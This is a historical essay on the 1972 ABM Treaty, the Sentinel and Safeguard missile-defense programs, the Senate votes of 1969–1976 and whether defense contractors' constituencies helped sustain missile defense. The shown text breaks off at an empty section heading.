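# Defense Contractors, Congress and the ABM Treaty, 1969–2002

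## What the ABM Treaty limited and who had a stake in missile defense

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited the defenses that the United States and the Soviet Union could build against long-range nuclear missiles. President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed it in Moscow on May 26, 1972, and it came into force that October. An ABM system consists of interceptor missiles, launchers and guidance radars, and is meant to destroy long-range ("strategic") ballistic missiles or their warheads in flight. The treaty allowed each country a small number of these weapons at fixed sites and banned a defense of the whole country. It had no end date. The United States left it on June 13, 2002, six months after President George W. Bush gave notice.

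The U.S. Army and its contractors kept designing and testing missile defense components throughout those thirty years. President Ronald Reagan greatly enlarged the effort in 1983 with the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), and in 1999 Congress made a nationwide defense a goal of national policy. Firms, agencies, towns and legislators had something to gain from this work. They may have helped end the treaty, or it may have ended because of ideology, new threats and presidents' choices. Judging between these explanations requires knowing what the two governments agreed to limit in 1972 and what they left unrestricted.

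### Why two nuclear powers limited their defenses

By the end of the 1960s each country had, or would soon have, enough nuclear missiles to destroy the other even after absorbing a surprise attack. In this standoff, which strategists call mutual deterrence, each government refrains from attacking because it expects retaliation. A missile defense disturbs the standoff even though it harms nobody by itself. If one country builds interceptors, the other can no longer be sure that its retaliation would arrive, and the obvious remedy is to add enough warheads and decoys to exhaust the interceptors. The first country then faces a larger offensive force than before and has a reason to enlarge its defense. In a crisis, even a defense far too small to stop a full attack is dangerous, because it might stop the few missiles that survive a first strike. A country with accurate missiles and a partial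 defense can therefore look to the other as if it is preparing to strike first.

American officials had known for years the argument that missile defense would fuel the arms race. *Missile Defense Thirty Years Ago* (Burr, 2000) includes a declassified 1965 report by a panel of the President's Science Advisory Committee on a system that the Army and Bell Telephone Laboratories wanted to build, chiefly against future Chinese missiles. The panel objected that the system could also work against Soviet missiles and would therefore encourage Moscow to build more of them, along with decoys. The Soviet government accepted the argument later. It had deployed a system around Moscow in the mid-1960s and defended it as a humane measure. But on November 28, 1969, in the opening weeks of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), its chief delegate, Vladimir Semenov, raised the possibility that a thin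 defense could "evolve into a system facilitating a first strike."

Doctrine was only part of the reason for the bargain. The technology was doubtful. According to Burr, even the contractors that devised the American system believed that its radars could not tell decoys from warheads. Congress also would pay for only a few sites of Safeguard, the ABM system that Nixon had proposed in 1969, mainly to protect missile silos. In 1970 the United States suggested limiting both countries to a defense of their capitals. Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, apparently expected a refusal, but the Soviets wanted tight limits and the proposal let them keep the Moscow system. Nixon and Kissinger then spent the next year or so trying to win back more sites, which suggests that the theory behind the treaty, that defenses are dangerous, had less support in Washington than the treaty's later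 reputation implies.

The preamble of the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) says that limits on defenses "would be a substantial factor in curbing the race in strategic offensive arms" and would lower the risk of nuclear war. Burr judges that the treaty prevented a race in defenses but may have only slightly reduced the offensive competition. A companion accord, the Interim Agreement, froze the number of offensive missile launchers for five years but did not limit the number of warheads on each missile.

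On the day of the Senate vote on the ABM Treaty, Senator Edmund Muskie observed that many new offensive weapons had begun as a means of getting through a large Soviet ABM defense (Congressional Record, 1972). His example was MIRV, the technology that lets one missile carry several separately aimed warheads. With defenses now limited, most of that rationale had gone, yet the Senate was taking up the treaty just after a military procurement bill that continued the offensive buildup. Muskie's example concerns offensive weapons, but it raises early on the possibility that a weapons program can continue after the reason given for it is gone.

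### The provisions behind the later disputes

Article I contains the central promise that neither party would deploy ABM systems to defend its whole territory or lay a "base" for such a defense. The Department of State (1972), in the article-by-article analysis it sent to Nixon that June, explained that "base" covered large radars in particular, including those built for other purposes that could serve a nationwide system.

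Article III made exceptions for two deployment areas in each country, one around its capital and one around a field of silos for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). Each area could have a radius of 150 kilometers and hold up to 100 launchers and 100 interceptors. ABM radars around the capital had to stand within six complexes, each no more than three kilometers across, while the silo field could have two large radars and eighteen smaller ones. These terms let the Soviet Union keep its Moscow system and the United States finish its Safeguard site near Grand Forks, North Dakota. The United States had to abandon a second site, already under construction near Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana. A protocol signed on July 3, 1974 cut the allowance to one area each.

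Article V restricts technology more than numbers. The parties agreed not to "develop, test, or deploy" ABM systems or components that were sea-based, air-based, space-based or mobile on land, so even testing an orbital interceptor would violate the treaty. The article also bans launchers that fire several interceptors at once or reload rapidly, since these would let a country quickly exceed the limits of Article III in a crisis. In 1985, a bitter dispute arose over how the definition in Article II and an agreed statement attached to the treaty applied to ABM technologies unknown in 1972, such as lasers.

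Article XIII of the treaty created the Standing Consultative Commission, where the two governments would discuss compliance, ambiguous situations, changes in the strategic situation and proposals for amendment. They supplied information to it voluntarily, and it could not impose a ruling on either of them. Under Article XIV, either party could propose amendments, and the two would review the treaty together every five years. An agreed amendment had to go through the same ratification procedure as the treaty itself, which in the United States meant another two-thirds vote in the Senate. Changing the text was therefore much harder than arguing about what it already meant.

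On paper, leaving the treaty was easier still. Article XV let a party withdraw on six months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject had jeopardized its supreme interests. The departing party had to name the events, but it alone judged whether they qualified. The State Department described the clause as standard for postwar arms control treaties. The American delegation had already named one possible ground on May 9, 1972, when it declared that failure to reach a fuller agreement on offensive weapons within five years could jeopardize American supreme interests and would be a basis for withdrawal.

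### What the treaty left free

The treaty does not contain the word "research." Article V restrains a country only once it begins to develop a forbidden system, so scientists on either side could study any kind of missile defense before that point. The negotiators had little scope to restrict earlier work because each side was to verify the other's compliance by its own "national technical means," such as satellites, which can photograph a launcher at a test range but not a design in a laboratory.

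The treaty restricted fixed, land-based systems much less. Article IV exempted development and testing at agreed ranges from the limits of Article III, but allowed each country no more than fifteen launchers at those ranges. The American ranges were White Sands in New Mexico and Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific. Article VII allowed each side to modernize and replace its existing systems. An American contractor could therefore design a new ground-based interceptor, test it at Kwajalein and improve it year after year without breaching the treaty, which also set no limit on either government's spending.

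The treaty did not limit air defense against bombers, the tracking of objects in space, or theater missile defense (TMD), which is defense against shorter-range missiles. Article VI barred both countries from giving non-ABM missiles, launchers or radars the ability to counter strategic missiles, and from testing them "in an ABM mode." But the treaty did not define "strategic," and the faster the missiles a theater defense can stop, the closer it comes to a forbidden defense. Washington and Moscow were still negotiating the dividing line in the 1990s. The Heritage Foundation's *Clinton is Bypassing the Senate on the ABM Treaty*, which took the side of the treaty's opponents, attacked President Bill Clinton for planning to settle the line through the Standing Consultative Commission without asking the Senate.

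The ABM Treaty tightly restricted the missile defenses the United States could deploy but placed far fewer restrictions on the work it could fund.

### The Senate vote of August 1972

The Senate approved the treaty by 88 votes to 2 on August 3, 1972, after the Foreign Relations Committee had approved it unanimously. Lang (2017), in *SMDC History*, a series by the historian of the Army's missile defense command, names the dissenters as James Buckley, a Conservative-Republican from New York, and James B. Allen, a Democrat from Alabama. They called the agreement immoral because it made the United States give up an available means of defending its people against nuclear attack. Reagan based his case for SDI on a similar moral claim eleven years later.

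The senators who voted for the treaty were less united than one would assume from the count. Muskie wanted it to lead to lower military spending. Gale McGee of Wyoming also supported it, but he told colleagues that the Soviets respected strength in bargaining and that the United States must preserve its position of strength. Senators could vote yes because they thought mutual vulnerability was the foundation of peace or because they considered the treaty a good deal for the moment.

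The Senate vote shows little sign of economic interest. Montana lost a construction project to the treaty, yet neither of its senators voted against ratification. Alabama housed the Army's missile development center at Huntsville, so Allen could conceivably have had a local motive, though his recorded objection was moral. The Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Nixon administration wanted to use the rest of the treaty's allowance to build a site around Washington, but Lang reports that the administration quietly dropped the idea when Congress and the public opposed it.

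### How a program can create its own supporters

A program-based constituency consists of the firms, agencies, workers, towns and legislators whose income, mission or standing depends on one government program continuing. In 1972, the constituency for missile defense included Bell Laboratories, the Army offices that ran Safeguard, the staff of the test ranges and the communities around the North Dakota site. Political scientists have two related explanations for why such a group might have influence out of proportion to its size.

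Anzia (2025), in *The Politics of Problem Solving*, summarizes an idea of the political scientist James Q. Wilson: when a policy brings large benefits to a small group and spreads its costs over a large one, the beneficiaries usually organize and the payers usually do not. If a hundred million taxpayers split the cost of a billion-dollar radar, each pays ten dollars, which is too little to make writing to Congress worthwhile. For the firm that builds the radar and the town where its workers live, the same decision may determine whether they prosper. Anzia also draws on R. Douglas Arnold's work on Congress for the point that legislators pay attention to whether voters can trace a result to a legislator's vote. Voters can trace a new building more easily than a benefit that arrives years later through a long chain of causes.

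The other explanation also considers how a policy, once adopted, changes later politics. In a 1935 book on the tariff, the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider wrote that "new policies create a new politics." Pierson (1993), in *When Effect Becomes Cause*, used the phrase in a review of research on this effect, which scholars had come to call policy feedback. Policies create "spoils," which give their beneficiaries a motive to mobilize for more. Pierson's example, from the work of Theda Skocpol, is the pensions paid to veterans of the American Civil War, who organized to demand further increases after the first ones. Policies can also build up the agencies that administer them. And they can make officials dependent on a group for information or skilled people, which gives the group more influence over the government's next decision.

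Pierson also describes lock-in, in which people make commitments around a policy that become hard to reverse. He takes its conditions from the economist Brian Arthur's work on technology. Lock-in is likely when starting costs are high, people get better at something by doing it, the value of a choice depends on others making the same one, and people back whatever they expect to win.

By this argument, a weapons program would create its own supporters. When Congress funds the research, a contractor hires engineers and builds a laboratory, an Army office gains staff and a budget, and a member of Congress gains employers in the district. The engineers learn things that nobody else knows, so the government asks them whether the program is working. Several years later, anyone who proposes cancellation faces opposition that did not exist when the program began.

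There are good reasons to treat this as a hypothesis. Pierson called the evidence on interest groups illustrative and said that nobody knew how common such effects were. His cases are mostly pensions, farm support and labor policy, which have millions of beneficiaries, whereas a weapons program has one customer and far fewer workers. New policies can also provoke opponents to organize. Contractors are not always as optimistic as the theory would predict, as Bell Laboratories' doubts about Safeguard show. Congress also closed the North Dakota site, the only place where the United States deployed an ABM system under the treaty, within a few years and over the Ford administration's objections. Burr describes this as the first time that the legislature had independently ended a nuclear weapons program. Any test of the theory must also consider the order of events, because support for missile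 defense that came before the contracts cannot have resulted from them.

The benefits of a treaty like the ABM Treaty, a lower risk of war and money saved on weapons, are spread thinly across the whole public and are hard to see, since voters cannot tell whether a vote in 1972 prevented a war. Its costs fall on the people who would have built the forbidden systems. In Wilson's scheme, those who bear such concentrated costs resist strongly, while those who share the benefits do little. The few Americans who earned a living from the ABM Treaty were some diplomats and government lawyers, the delegation to the Standing Consultative Commission, and the staff of a handful of private groups funded largely by grants.

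Eric Patashnik's book *Reforms at Risk* examines why some domestic reforms last when organized interests would prefer to undo them. According to a summary published by Brown University, lasting reforms break up the existing network of interests around a policy and build a new set of supporters. The ABM Treaty did neither, since it stopped the Montana site but left the Army offices, the test ranges and the contractors' research in place. Patashnik also warns, according to the Niskanen Center's introduction to an interview with him, that opponents of a reform can regroup as decisions move to other venues and later officials. The treaty's opponents had several such openings, including the annual defense budget, the Standing Consultative Commission and each new administration's lawyers.

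But a treaty, unlike a domestic reform, has a foreign government to defend it. The Soviet Union had a direct and concentrated interest in its missiles getting through, and it could respond to an American breach by building more of them. This may help explain why the treaty lasted thirty years even though so few Americans profited from it.

### Timeline, 1969 to 2002

- **March 1969:** Nixon proposes the Safeguard system.
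- **August 1969:** Vice President Spiro Agnew breaks a tie in the Senate in favor of Safeguard.
- **November 1969:** The SALT negotiations open in Helsinki.
- **May 26, 1972:** Nixon and Brezhnev sign the ABM Treaty.
- **August 3, 1972:** The Senate approves it, 88–2.
- **October 3, 1972:** The treaty enters into force.
- **July 3, 1974:** A protocol reduces each country to one site.
- **1975–1976:** Congress closes the North Dakota site.
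- **March 23, 1983:** Reagan announces the research program that becomes SDI.
- **October 1985:** The Reagan administration adopts a broader reading of the treaty, under which the United States could develop and test space-based lasers and similar systems.
- **1996:** The Senate debates the Defend America Act, which Senator Edward Kennedy describes in the Congressional Record as the "star wars" system of the 1980s under a new name.
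- **September 1997:** The United States and Russia sign agreements separating theater defenses from ABM systems. Clinton never submits them to the Senate.
- **July 1999:** Clinton signs the National Missile Defense Act.
- **September 2000:** Clinton leaves the decision to deploy a national missile defense to the next president.
- **December 13, 2001:** Bush gives notice under Article XV, according to the Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*.
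- **June 13, 2002:** The American withdrawal takes effect.

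## How the Safeguard deployment plan divided the Senate in 1969 and 1970

For most of the 1960s, Congress paid for missile defense research with little argument. The Army and its contractors tested radars and interceptors at remote ranges, and few voters had reason to object. To deploy the system, however, the Pentagon had to name the places where it would put nuclear-armed interceptors. In the dispute that followed, the Senate came within one vote of stopping the program.

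### One set of equipment, three purposes

The Army began designing defenses against ballistic missiles in the 1950s and gave most of the designs the name Nike. Stuart Symington, a Missouri Democrat with seventeen years on the Armed Services Committee, described their history in the Senate debate of August 6, 1969 (Congressional Record, 1969). He said that Nike-Zeus led to Nike-X, and that the Pentagon then combined parts of both in a system it called first Sentinel and then Safeguard. Richard Russell of Georgia, who supported the system, said the research had so far cost more than $5 billion.

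Safeguard had two kinds of interceptor, two kinds of radar and the computers that connected them. A perimeter acquisition radar would detect an incoming warhead at long range and predict its path. A missile site radar would then track it and guide the interceptors. Spartan, a long-range interceptor derived from Nike-Zeus, would attack the warhead above the atmosphere. Sprint, a short-range interceptor from Nike-X, would have only seconds to intercept any warhead that got past Spartan. Both interceptors carried nuclear warheads.

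Safeguard differed from its predecessor, Sentinel, much more in purpose than in equipment. The Army had designed Nike-X to defend American cities against a large Soviet attack. President Lyndon Johnson's officials thought that such a defense would be difficult, expensive and destabilizing. But according to Nancy Gallagher's *Congress and Missile Defense*, Democrats in Congress warned of an "ABM gap" that could become an issue in the 1968 election, and Johnson then asked for money for a thin defense. In September 1967 his secretary of defense, Robert McNamara, announced that this system, called Sentinel, would be aimed at China. On March 14, 1969, Nixon replaced it with Safeguard, whose first task was to protect American missile silos from a Soviet attack. Senator Charles Percy, an Illinois Republican, pointed out that the two systems used the same missiles, radars and computers.

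The reason given for the missile defense system changed twice while the hardware stayed the same. This is weaker evidence than it seems that contractors were keeping the program going, though the suspicion is reasonable. A radar that can track a Chinese warhead can also track a Soviet one, and the threat to the silos was not invented. Henry Jackson, a Washington Democrat and one of Safeguard's main defenders, told the Senate that the Soviet Union had considerably more than 230 of its very large SS-9 missiles in service or under construction, more than American intelligence had expected by then.

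Some of the largest firms in American industry worked on Safeguard. Western Electric, the manufacturing arm of the telephone company AT&T, held the prime contract, and its sister company Bell Telephone Laboratories designed the system. Subcontractors made most of the main equipment: McDonnell Douglas built Spartan, Martin Marietta built Sprint, Raytheon built the missile site radar, and General Electric built the perimeter acquisition radar. The Army managed these firms largely from Huntsville, Alabama, and would operate the finished sites. It had its own stake in the sites because missile defense was its one large part in strategic nuclear weapons. The Air Force had the bombers and land-based missiles, and the Navy had the submarines.

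### Neighbors and scientists against Sentinel

Sentinel had little trouble in the Senate at first. In April 1968 Gaylord Nelson, a Wisconsin Democrat, proposed deleting its funding and got 17 votes. On June 24 John Sherman Cooper, a Kentucky Republican, tried to bar spending on an ABM system until July 1969 but lost by 34 to 52, according to *90th Congress > Senate > Vote 469* in Voteview's database of congressional roll calls.

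The Army then began to look for land in the suburbs of Boston, Chicago, Seattle and other cities. Residents near the proposed sites protested that the nuclear-tipped interceptors were more likely to damage their homes than to protect them, Gallagher writes. Sentinel did not fit James Q. Wilson's pattern of concentrated benefits and thinly spread costs, because it also imposed a large and visible cost on the suburbs. Suburban residents had as much reason to organize as the contractors did, and a site near a big city would alarm far more people than it employed.

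Scientists had objected earlier, on different grounds. In March 1968 the physicists Richard Garwin and Hans Bethe argued in *Scientific American* that China could build missiles to penetrate the thin Sentinel defense, whose characteristics the government had widely publicized. The Federation of American Scientists agreed and added that the means of doing so were simple and cheap. The physicists and the federation both warned that Sentinel would create pressure for a heavy system against the Soviet Union costing $40 billion or more. Nelson read their case into the Congressional Record. Garwin and Bethe were hard to dismiss as outsiders because both had long worked on American nuclear weapons.

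Traditionally only administration witnesses had testified on defense policy, according to Gallagher, but congressional committees now invited independent scientists who opposed missile defense. This gave senators a second opinion and weakened the influence that contractors and program offices normally have over technical judgments.

Jackson thought his colleagues were giving the critics too much credit. He read out a list of eminent scientists who had wrongly doubted the hydrogen bomb, the intercontinental missile and the method NASA used to reach the moon. Jerome Wiesner, once President Kennedy's science adviser and now a leading opponent of the ABM, appeared on the list twice. Jackson then named nine scientists who supported Safeguard, among them the physicists Eugene Wigner, John Wheeler and Freeman Dyson. His argument showed that senators could not leave the decision to the experts, though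 it did not show that Safeguard would work, and he did not claim that it did.

### Why moving the sites did not end the opposition

Nixon's plan eventually called for twelve sites, but it began with two at thinly populated missile fields around Grand Forks Air Force Base in North Dakota and Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana. Gallagher describes the move as an attempt to get around public opposition. The people now affected were few and already lived beside missile silos, and a large construction project could bring business to a small town.

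The move came too late to settle the argument in the Senate, which had already spread from the suburban sites to the arms race and the defense budget. It also gave critics a new technical objection. Cooper cited scientists who had worked on ballistic missile systems for years and testified that the equipment was not designed to defend silos. Its weak point was the missile site radar. A minority report from the Armed Services Committee, quoted in the Congressional Record, put the radar's resistance to blast at less than a tenth of a silo's. Each site had only one such radar, which guided both kinds of interceptor. The Soviet Union could therefore disable a site's radar with its smaller SS-11 missiles, of which it had hundreds, before attacking the silos with SS-9s.

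Symington argued that the Soviet Union could overwhelm Safeguard by building a modest number of additional SS-9s. The Pentagon replied that this would be too expensive, at $30 million per missile. Symington found the figure hard to believe because the newest American missile, Minuteman III, cost less than $5 million.

Supporters answered some of these objections. Barry Goldwater of Arizona said that the radars and computers were well within American abilities, since the location of every Soviet silo was known and a missile fired from one could deviate only slightly from a predictable path. Jack Miller of Iowa argued that only service testing could settle whether Safeguard worked, and that service testing required deployment. Cooper thought the same uncertainty justified waiting a year. He said the Senate would lose very little by doing so, because no part of the system could be in place during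 the coming fiscal year and the interceptors' warheads would not be ready until 1974.

### August 6, 1969: three votes in one day

By the summer, the two committees most concerned disagreed over deployment. Nelson told the Senate that Foreign Relations stood 10 to 4 against it and Armed Services 10 to 8 in favor. In a report to Ottawa, which appears in the University of Toronto's *30 June 1969*, the Canadian ambassador gave the Armed Services vote as 10 to 7 with one abstention. He expected the full Senate to divide about 51 to 49.

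The military procurement bill for fiscal year 1970 contained about $759 million for Safeguard, including about $345 million to start deployment and $400.9 million for research and development. The main challenge was an amendment by Cooper and Philip Hart, a Michigan Democrat, that would have kept the research money but barred deployment for the year. Supporters wanted the Army to test the equipment at Kwajalein, its Pacific range, and to put none of it in North Dakota or Montana.

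Before voting on the Cooper–Hart amendment, the Senate considered a substitute from Margaret Chase Smith of Maine, the senior Republican on the Armed Services Committee. Smith proposed to forbid all spending on Safeguard and its components, including research. Harry Byrd of Virginia, who supported the system, welcomed her proposal as the only clear choice. The Senate rejected it 89 to 11. Most opponents of deployment, including Cooper and Hart, voted against it because they wanted research to continue. Percy had urged Smith to support the Cooper–Hart amendment if hers failed. He argued that it would give her 99 percent of what she wanted, because research would cost only about 1 percent of the $40 billion that some people expected deployment to cost.

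This lopsided vote is more useful than the close ones for understanding the later history of missile defense. Half the Senate was willing to block the Army from building Safeguard, but very few senators wanted to end the contractors' work on it.

Smith offered a new version that afternoon. It repeated the ban on Safeguard word for word but exempted money for components of "any other advanced antiballistic missile system" or other weapon. The summary in Voteview's *91st Congress > Senate > Vote 54* describes only the added exemption, which makes the ban look like a protection for research. The full text is in the Congressional Record.

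The senators disagreed about what the new version meant. Russell said that it would strangle Safeguard "in the crib." Spessard Holland of Florida calculated that it would eliminate the $400.9 million for research that the Cooper–Hart amendment would have kept, and leave only $141 million for Nike-X. Percy then asked Smith whether the Army could still redesign the missile site radar and go on testing Sprint and Spartan, and she said that it could. Symington joked that the Pentagon should change the name again, to Lifeguard, and carry on. Norris Cotton of New Hampshire warned seriously that the Pentagon would continue its Safeguard research by "subtlety and circumvention," although Cooper and Hart had been willing to permit that research explicitly.

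Cooper and Hart nevertheless backed Smith's amendment, and the Senate split 50 to 50. Vice President Spiro Agnew, who could vote only in a tie, voted no. The amendment would have failed without his vote because a tie defeats an amendment, though people often say he saved Safeguard. One more senator on Smith's side would have changed the outcome, although after that debate it is hard to know how much work the Pentagon would have stopped.

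The Senate then rejected the Cooper–Hart amendment by 49 to 51. The two tallies differed only because Smith voted for her own proposal and against theirs. Her vote fits the position she had taken all day against spending on Safeguard in any form, since the Cooper–Hart amendment would have kept paying for its development.

### Who stood where

The vote split partly along party lines. Thirty-six Democrats and 13 Republicans voted for the Cooper–Hart amendment, while 30 Republicans and 21 Democrats voted against it. Fourteen of those 21 Democrats came from former Confederate states, where senators tended to be conservative on defense.

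Local benefit explains the vote less well, at least at first sight. Construction would begin in North Dakota and Montana, but three of their four senators voted to stop it: Quentin Burdick of North Dakota and both Montanans, Lee Metcalf and Mike Mansfield, the majority leader. The fourth, Milton Young of North Dakota, supported the system. Both senators from New Jersey, where Bell Laboratories had its design center, and both from Massachusetts, the home of Raytheon, opposed deployment. Both senators from Alabama, where the Army ran the program, and both from Florida, where Martin Marietta worked on Sprint, supported it. Statistical studies have since tested the connection more carefully, but a list of contractors would not have been enough to predict the roll call.

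The speeches are weak evidence of whether defense contracts influenced votes, because a senator who wanted a contract for his state would probably not have said so. John Pastore, a Rhode Island Democrat who supported Safeguard, called it nonsense to treat everyone on his side as a captive of industry. Some opponents also came from industry. Percy said that he and Symington, who both voted against deployment, had been members of the military-industrial complex for about a quarter of a century.

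Gale McGee of Wyoming probably spoke for several uncertain senators. He admitted that if he were still a professor, he would be campaigning against the ABM. But he reasoned that if the country deployed Safeguard and did not need it, it would have wasted several billion dollars, whereas if it needed Safeguard and did not have it, the mistake could be fatal. He therefore voted with the president. This argument does not depend on contractors, and it would justify almost any defensive weapon that had some chance of working. It also holds only if building the system does no harm beyond the expense, which opponents denied. Charles Goodell, a New York Republican, expected the Soviet Union to respond by putting more warheads on each missile.

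### August 7 and the following year

Thomas McIntyre, a New Hampshire Democrat who had voted for the Cooper–Hart amendment, offered a compromise late on August 6. It would have allowed the Army to buy radars, computers and related electronics and to install them only at the Grand Forks and Malmstrom bases. Sprint and Spartan missiles could be produced only for testing. The Army could not buy or install operational missiles, build silos for them or acquire land for further sites.

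The Senate debated McIntyre's compromise for two hours the next day and rejected it by 27 votes to 70, according to Voteview's *Vote 56*. At least 22 of the 49 senators who had supported the Cooper–Hart amendment did not support McIntyre's. Opponents of deployment had reason to reject it because they feared that an early start would commit the country to a particular design, and the compromise would have installed the most expensive parts of that design. Supporters had no need to bargain because they had already won.

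Smith tried again in December, when the Senate took up the bill that provided the money. Her amendment to remove nearly all of Safeguard's funds failed by 36 to 49, according to Voteview's *Vote 211*. She had won only 11 votes for a similar ban in August.

In 1970 the administration asked for money to extend Safeguard to more sites. On August 12 the Senate rejected two proposals to cut the program's funding. Harold Hughes, an Iowa Democrat, proposed deleting the funds for further work at the two sites already approved, and lost 33 to 62. Cooper proposed keeping the funds for those sites but striking $322.2 million for additional ones, and lost 47 to 52. The descriptions and counts come from Voteview's *Vote 482* and *Vote 483*.

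At least fourteen senators who were willing to stop Safeguard from spreading would not vote to abandon the sites where work had begun. One possible explanation is that a project becomes harder to cancel once it has workers and a location. Another is that arms control talks with the Soviet Union had opened the previous November, and a senator could reasonably want to keep two sites to trade away while refusing to pay for more.

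### Was Safeguard a bargaining chip?

Perhaps the most effective argument for Safeguard was that it would help the United States in arms talks with Moscow, since this could win over senators who doubted that the system would work. Pastore said that he had asked Nixon directly whether deployment would interfere with disarmament talks, and that Nixon had replied, "It will strengthen my hand." John Stennis of Mississippi, who managed the bill, accused the opponents of undermining a president on his way to a negotiation. Jackson made the most careful case. He argued that Moscow would not agree to limit its own defenses if the United States gave up Safeguard before the talks began, but that the two countries might agree on a ceiling for each side if Congress kept the program alive.

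Less than three years later, the ABM Treaty set the kind of ceiling Jackson had forecast. Opponents had expected deployment to spoil the negotiations. Nelson told the Senate that it could not throw a new weapon into the arms race and then join the Russians in meaningful talks, but the talks produced the treaty.

The agreement came after the votes, but that does not prove the votes produced it. Pastore made a similar argument from timing. The Senate approved money for Sentinel on June 24, 1968, and three days later the Soviet foreign minister announced that his government was ready to discuss limits on offensive and defensive missiles. Pastore said the Soviets had shown no willingness to talk before then. But according to the chronology he placed in the Congressional Record, President Johnson announced in March 1967 that the Soviet premier had agreed to discussions on the same subject. The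 chronology also records a Soviet declaration on January 20, 1969, almost two months before Nixon proposed Safeguard, that Moscow was ready for talks on limits that included defensive systems. Safeguard therefore cannot have been what first persuaded the Soviets to talk, though Sentinel may have encouraged them.

Gallagher argues that Nixon wanted the treaty to permit more sites but accepted a limit of two, later one, because he feared that Congress would otherwise cut all his funding for missile defense. She says this in a single sentence and cites no document, so it should be read as a historian's judgment about Nixon's motive and not as a finding. It is plausible, because the administration had won the Senate votes by two in 1969 and by five in 1970, and Congress went on to reduce the number of sites it would fund. Nixon would have given up little by agreeing not to build sites that he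 was unlikely to get.

These two explanations answer different questions, although they are often set against each other. The bargaining argument may explain why Congress kept paying for a system that half the Senate did not want deployed, and why the Soviet Union had something to gain from a treaty. Gallagher's argument explains why the limit was so low. There is still some tension between them, because a bargaining chip is more useful when the other side believes that its owner will build the weapon, and anyone in Moscow who followed the debates in Washington could see that this was in doubt. Soviet leaders would have had little reason to offer anything for Safeguard if they had been certain that Congress would soon cancel it. The best evidence would be Soviet records of how they judged its chances.

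The bargaining argument also had a weakness for the contractors, because it gave senators a reason to pay for Safeguard until there was an agreement, but not for long afterward. Once the treaty was in force, the system had to be worth its cost as a defense, and Congress soon decided that it was not.

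## How research the treaty allowed kept a contracting base alive

The Safeguard site in North Dakota reached full operation on October 1, 1975, and the House voted the next day to shut it down. By then Congress had appropriated more than $5.8 billion for Safeguard, and the North Dakota complex alone had cost about $906 million. But the Army kept its missile defense office in Huntsville, Alabama, its test range at Kwajalein and a smaller set of contracts. When Reagan expanded the missile defense effort in 1983, much of the new money went through them.

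*Origins of the Strategic Defense Initiative* (Baucom, 1989) gives a detailed account of the years between. Baucom was the official historian of the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization (SDIO), the Pentagon office that ran SDI. The post gave him access to most of the people involved, but also some reason to treat the program favorably.

### Safeguard's last months

Pentagon studies helped persuade the House. In September 1975 they showed the Appropriations Committee that Soviet missiles with multiple warheads could overwhelm the site and that its large radars were as vulnerable as critics had said in 1969. House members also learned that the Pentagon had been planning for two years to deactivate the site on July 1, 1976. Congress overruled the administration and hastened the shutdown, but the two had been arguing about only roughly nine months of operation.

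Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger asked the Senate to keep the site open. He wanted the Army to gain experience running such a complex system, and he thought the United States should get some concession from the Soviets before giving up the site. Senator Edward Kennedy of Massachusetts, a leading opponent of the ABM since 1969, narrowly lost a first attempt to close the site on November 14. Four days later he offered a compromise that kept the long-range perimeter acquisition radar, which could give early warning of an attack, and shut everything else. The compromise passed 52 to 47 and became law in February 1976.

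By Baucom's account, a third of the people in the nearby town of Langdon lost their jobs. Langdon had the kind of concentrated stake that Wilson's theory describes, but it still failed to keep the installation. It was a small town in a thinly populated state, and it was defending only one installation, which the owner had already decided to leave.

### Research without production orders

The Army was working on a replacement for Safeguard before Safeguard was finished. McDonnell Douglas was developing the replacement, Site Defense, with a more agile version of the Sprint interceptor, smaller and sturdier radars and a commercial computer. The Army planned to build a prototype at Kwajalein, and Schlesinger requested $160 million for it for fiscal 1975. Congress told the Army to drop the prototype and turn the project into general research.

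The Army's missile defense program received $1.4 billion for all purposes in fiscal 1972, but the Pentagon requested only $440 million for fiscal 1975. Major General Robert Marshall, who managed the program, told Congress in 1976 that for twenty years it had aimed to develop and deploy a system. He said it would now continue at a roughly constant level of effort as a hedge against an uncertain future. One half of the program would look for better components, and the other would test whether those components could work together as a defense.

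Even a constant level of funding was hard to maintain. In the spring of 1976 the Senate cut the request for the second half of the program from $118 million to $100 million, and its Appropriations Committee then cut it to $75 million. James Allen of Alabama, one of the two senators who had voted against the ABM Treaty, protested that the Army was being punished for following the Senate's own instructions. As with his vote against the treaty, he may have acted out of local interest or conviction. After the Pentagon appealed, a conference with the House restored the figure to $100 million.

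The restriction to research also weakened the effect described by the theory that weapons programs create their own supporters. Defense firms make most of their money from production, and Baucom writes that the Army found it hard to keep contractors interested without the prospect of orders. The program's constituency in the late 1970s was therefore weak compared with that of a bomber program, for example. It kept the Army office and the range operating, but it could not stop Congress from closing a finished site or canceling its successor.

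### What the Army learned at Kwajalein

The experiments of these years addressed the faults that had made Safeguard easy to attack, including its limited computing power. Baucom gives the example of a radar that scans 200 warheads twenty times a second, which requires a computer that can handle twelve million instructions a second. Safeguard's custom-built computer could handle about ten million. By 1976 the Army's research center was using a Burroughs Corporation computer that could handle up to 800 million.

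A harder problem was telling warheads from everything that travels with them. Radar cannot separate warheads from decoys in space. When they fall back into the atmosphere, the light decoys slow down and drop behind, but the booster rocket breaks into pieces, some large enough to look like warheads on radar. The Army turned to infrared sensors, which detect heat. In a 1979 test at Kwajalein, a ground-based infrared sensor found and followed a warhead amid booster debris 40 percent of the time, while the radars could not find it. In September 1980 the Army successfully tested an infrared sensor that Boeing and Hughes Aircraft had developed to observe warheads from space.

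These advances made it possible to consider an interceptor that finds its own target and destroys it by collision, without a nuclear warhead. Lockheed built one for the Homing Overlay Experiment. A modified Minuteman missile launched from Kwajalein carried the interceptor above the atmosphere, where it used an infrared sensor and computer to steer toward a dummy warhead fired from California. Just before impact, it opened a frame of weighted ribs, like the skeleton of an umbrella, to widen the area it would strike. Earlier flights had only partly succeeded, but on June 10, 1984, an interceptor hit the target.

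The treaty allowed this kind of test because the interceptor was ground-based and fired from an agreed range. SDI was a year old when the test succeeded, but the Army had planned the experiment in the 1970s, on the budget that Congress had kept trimming.

### How the limits turned research toward space

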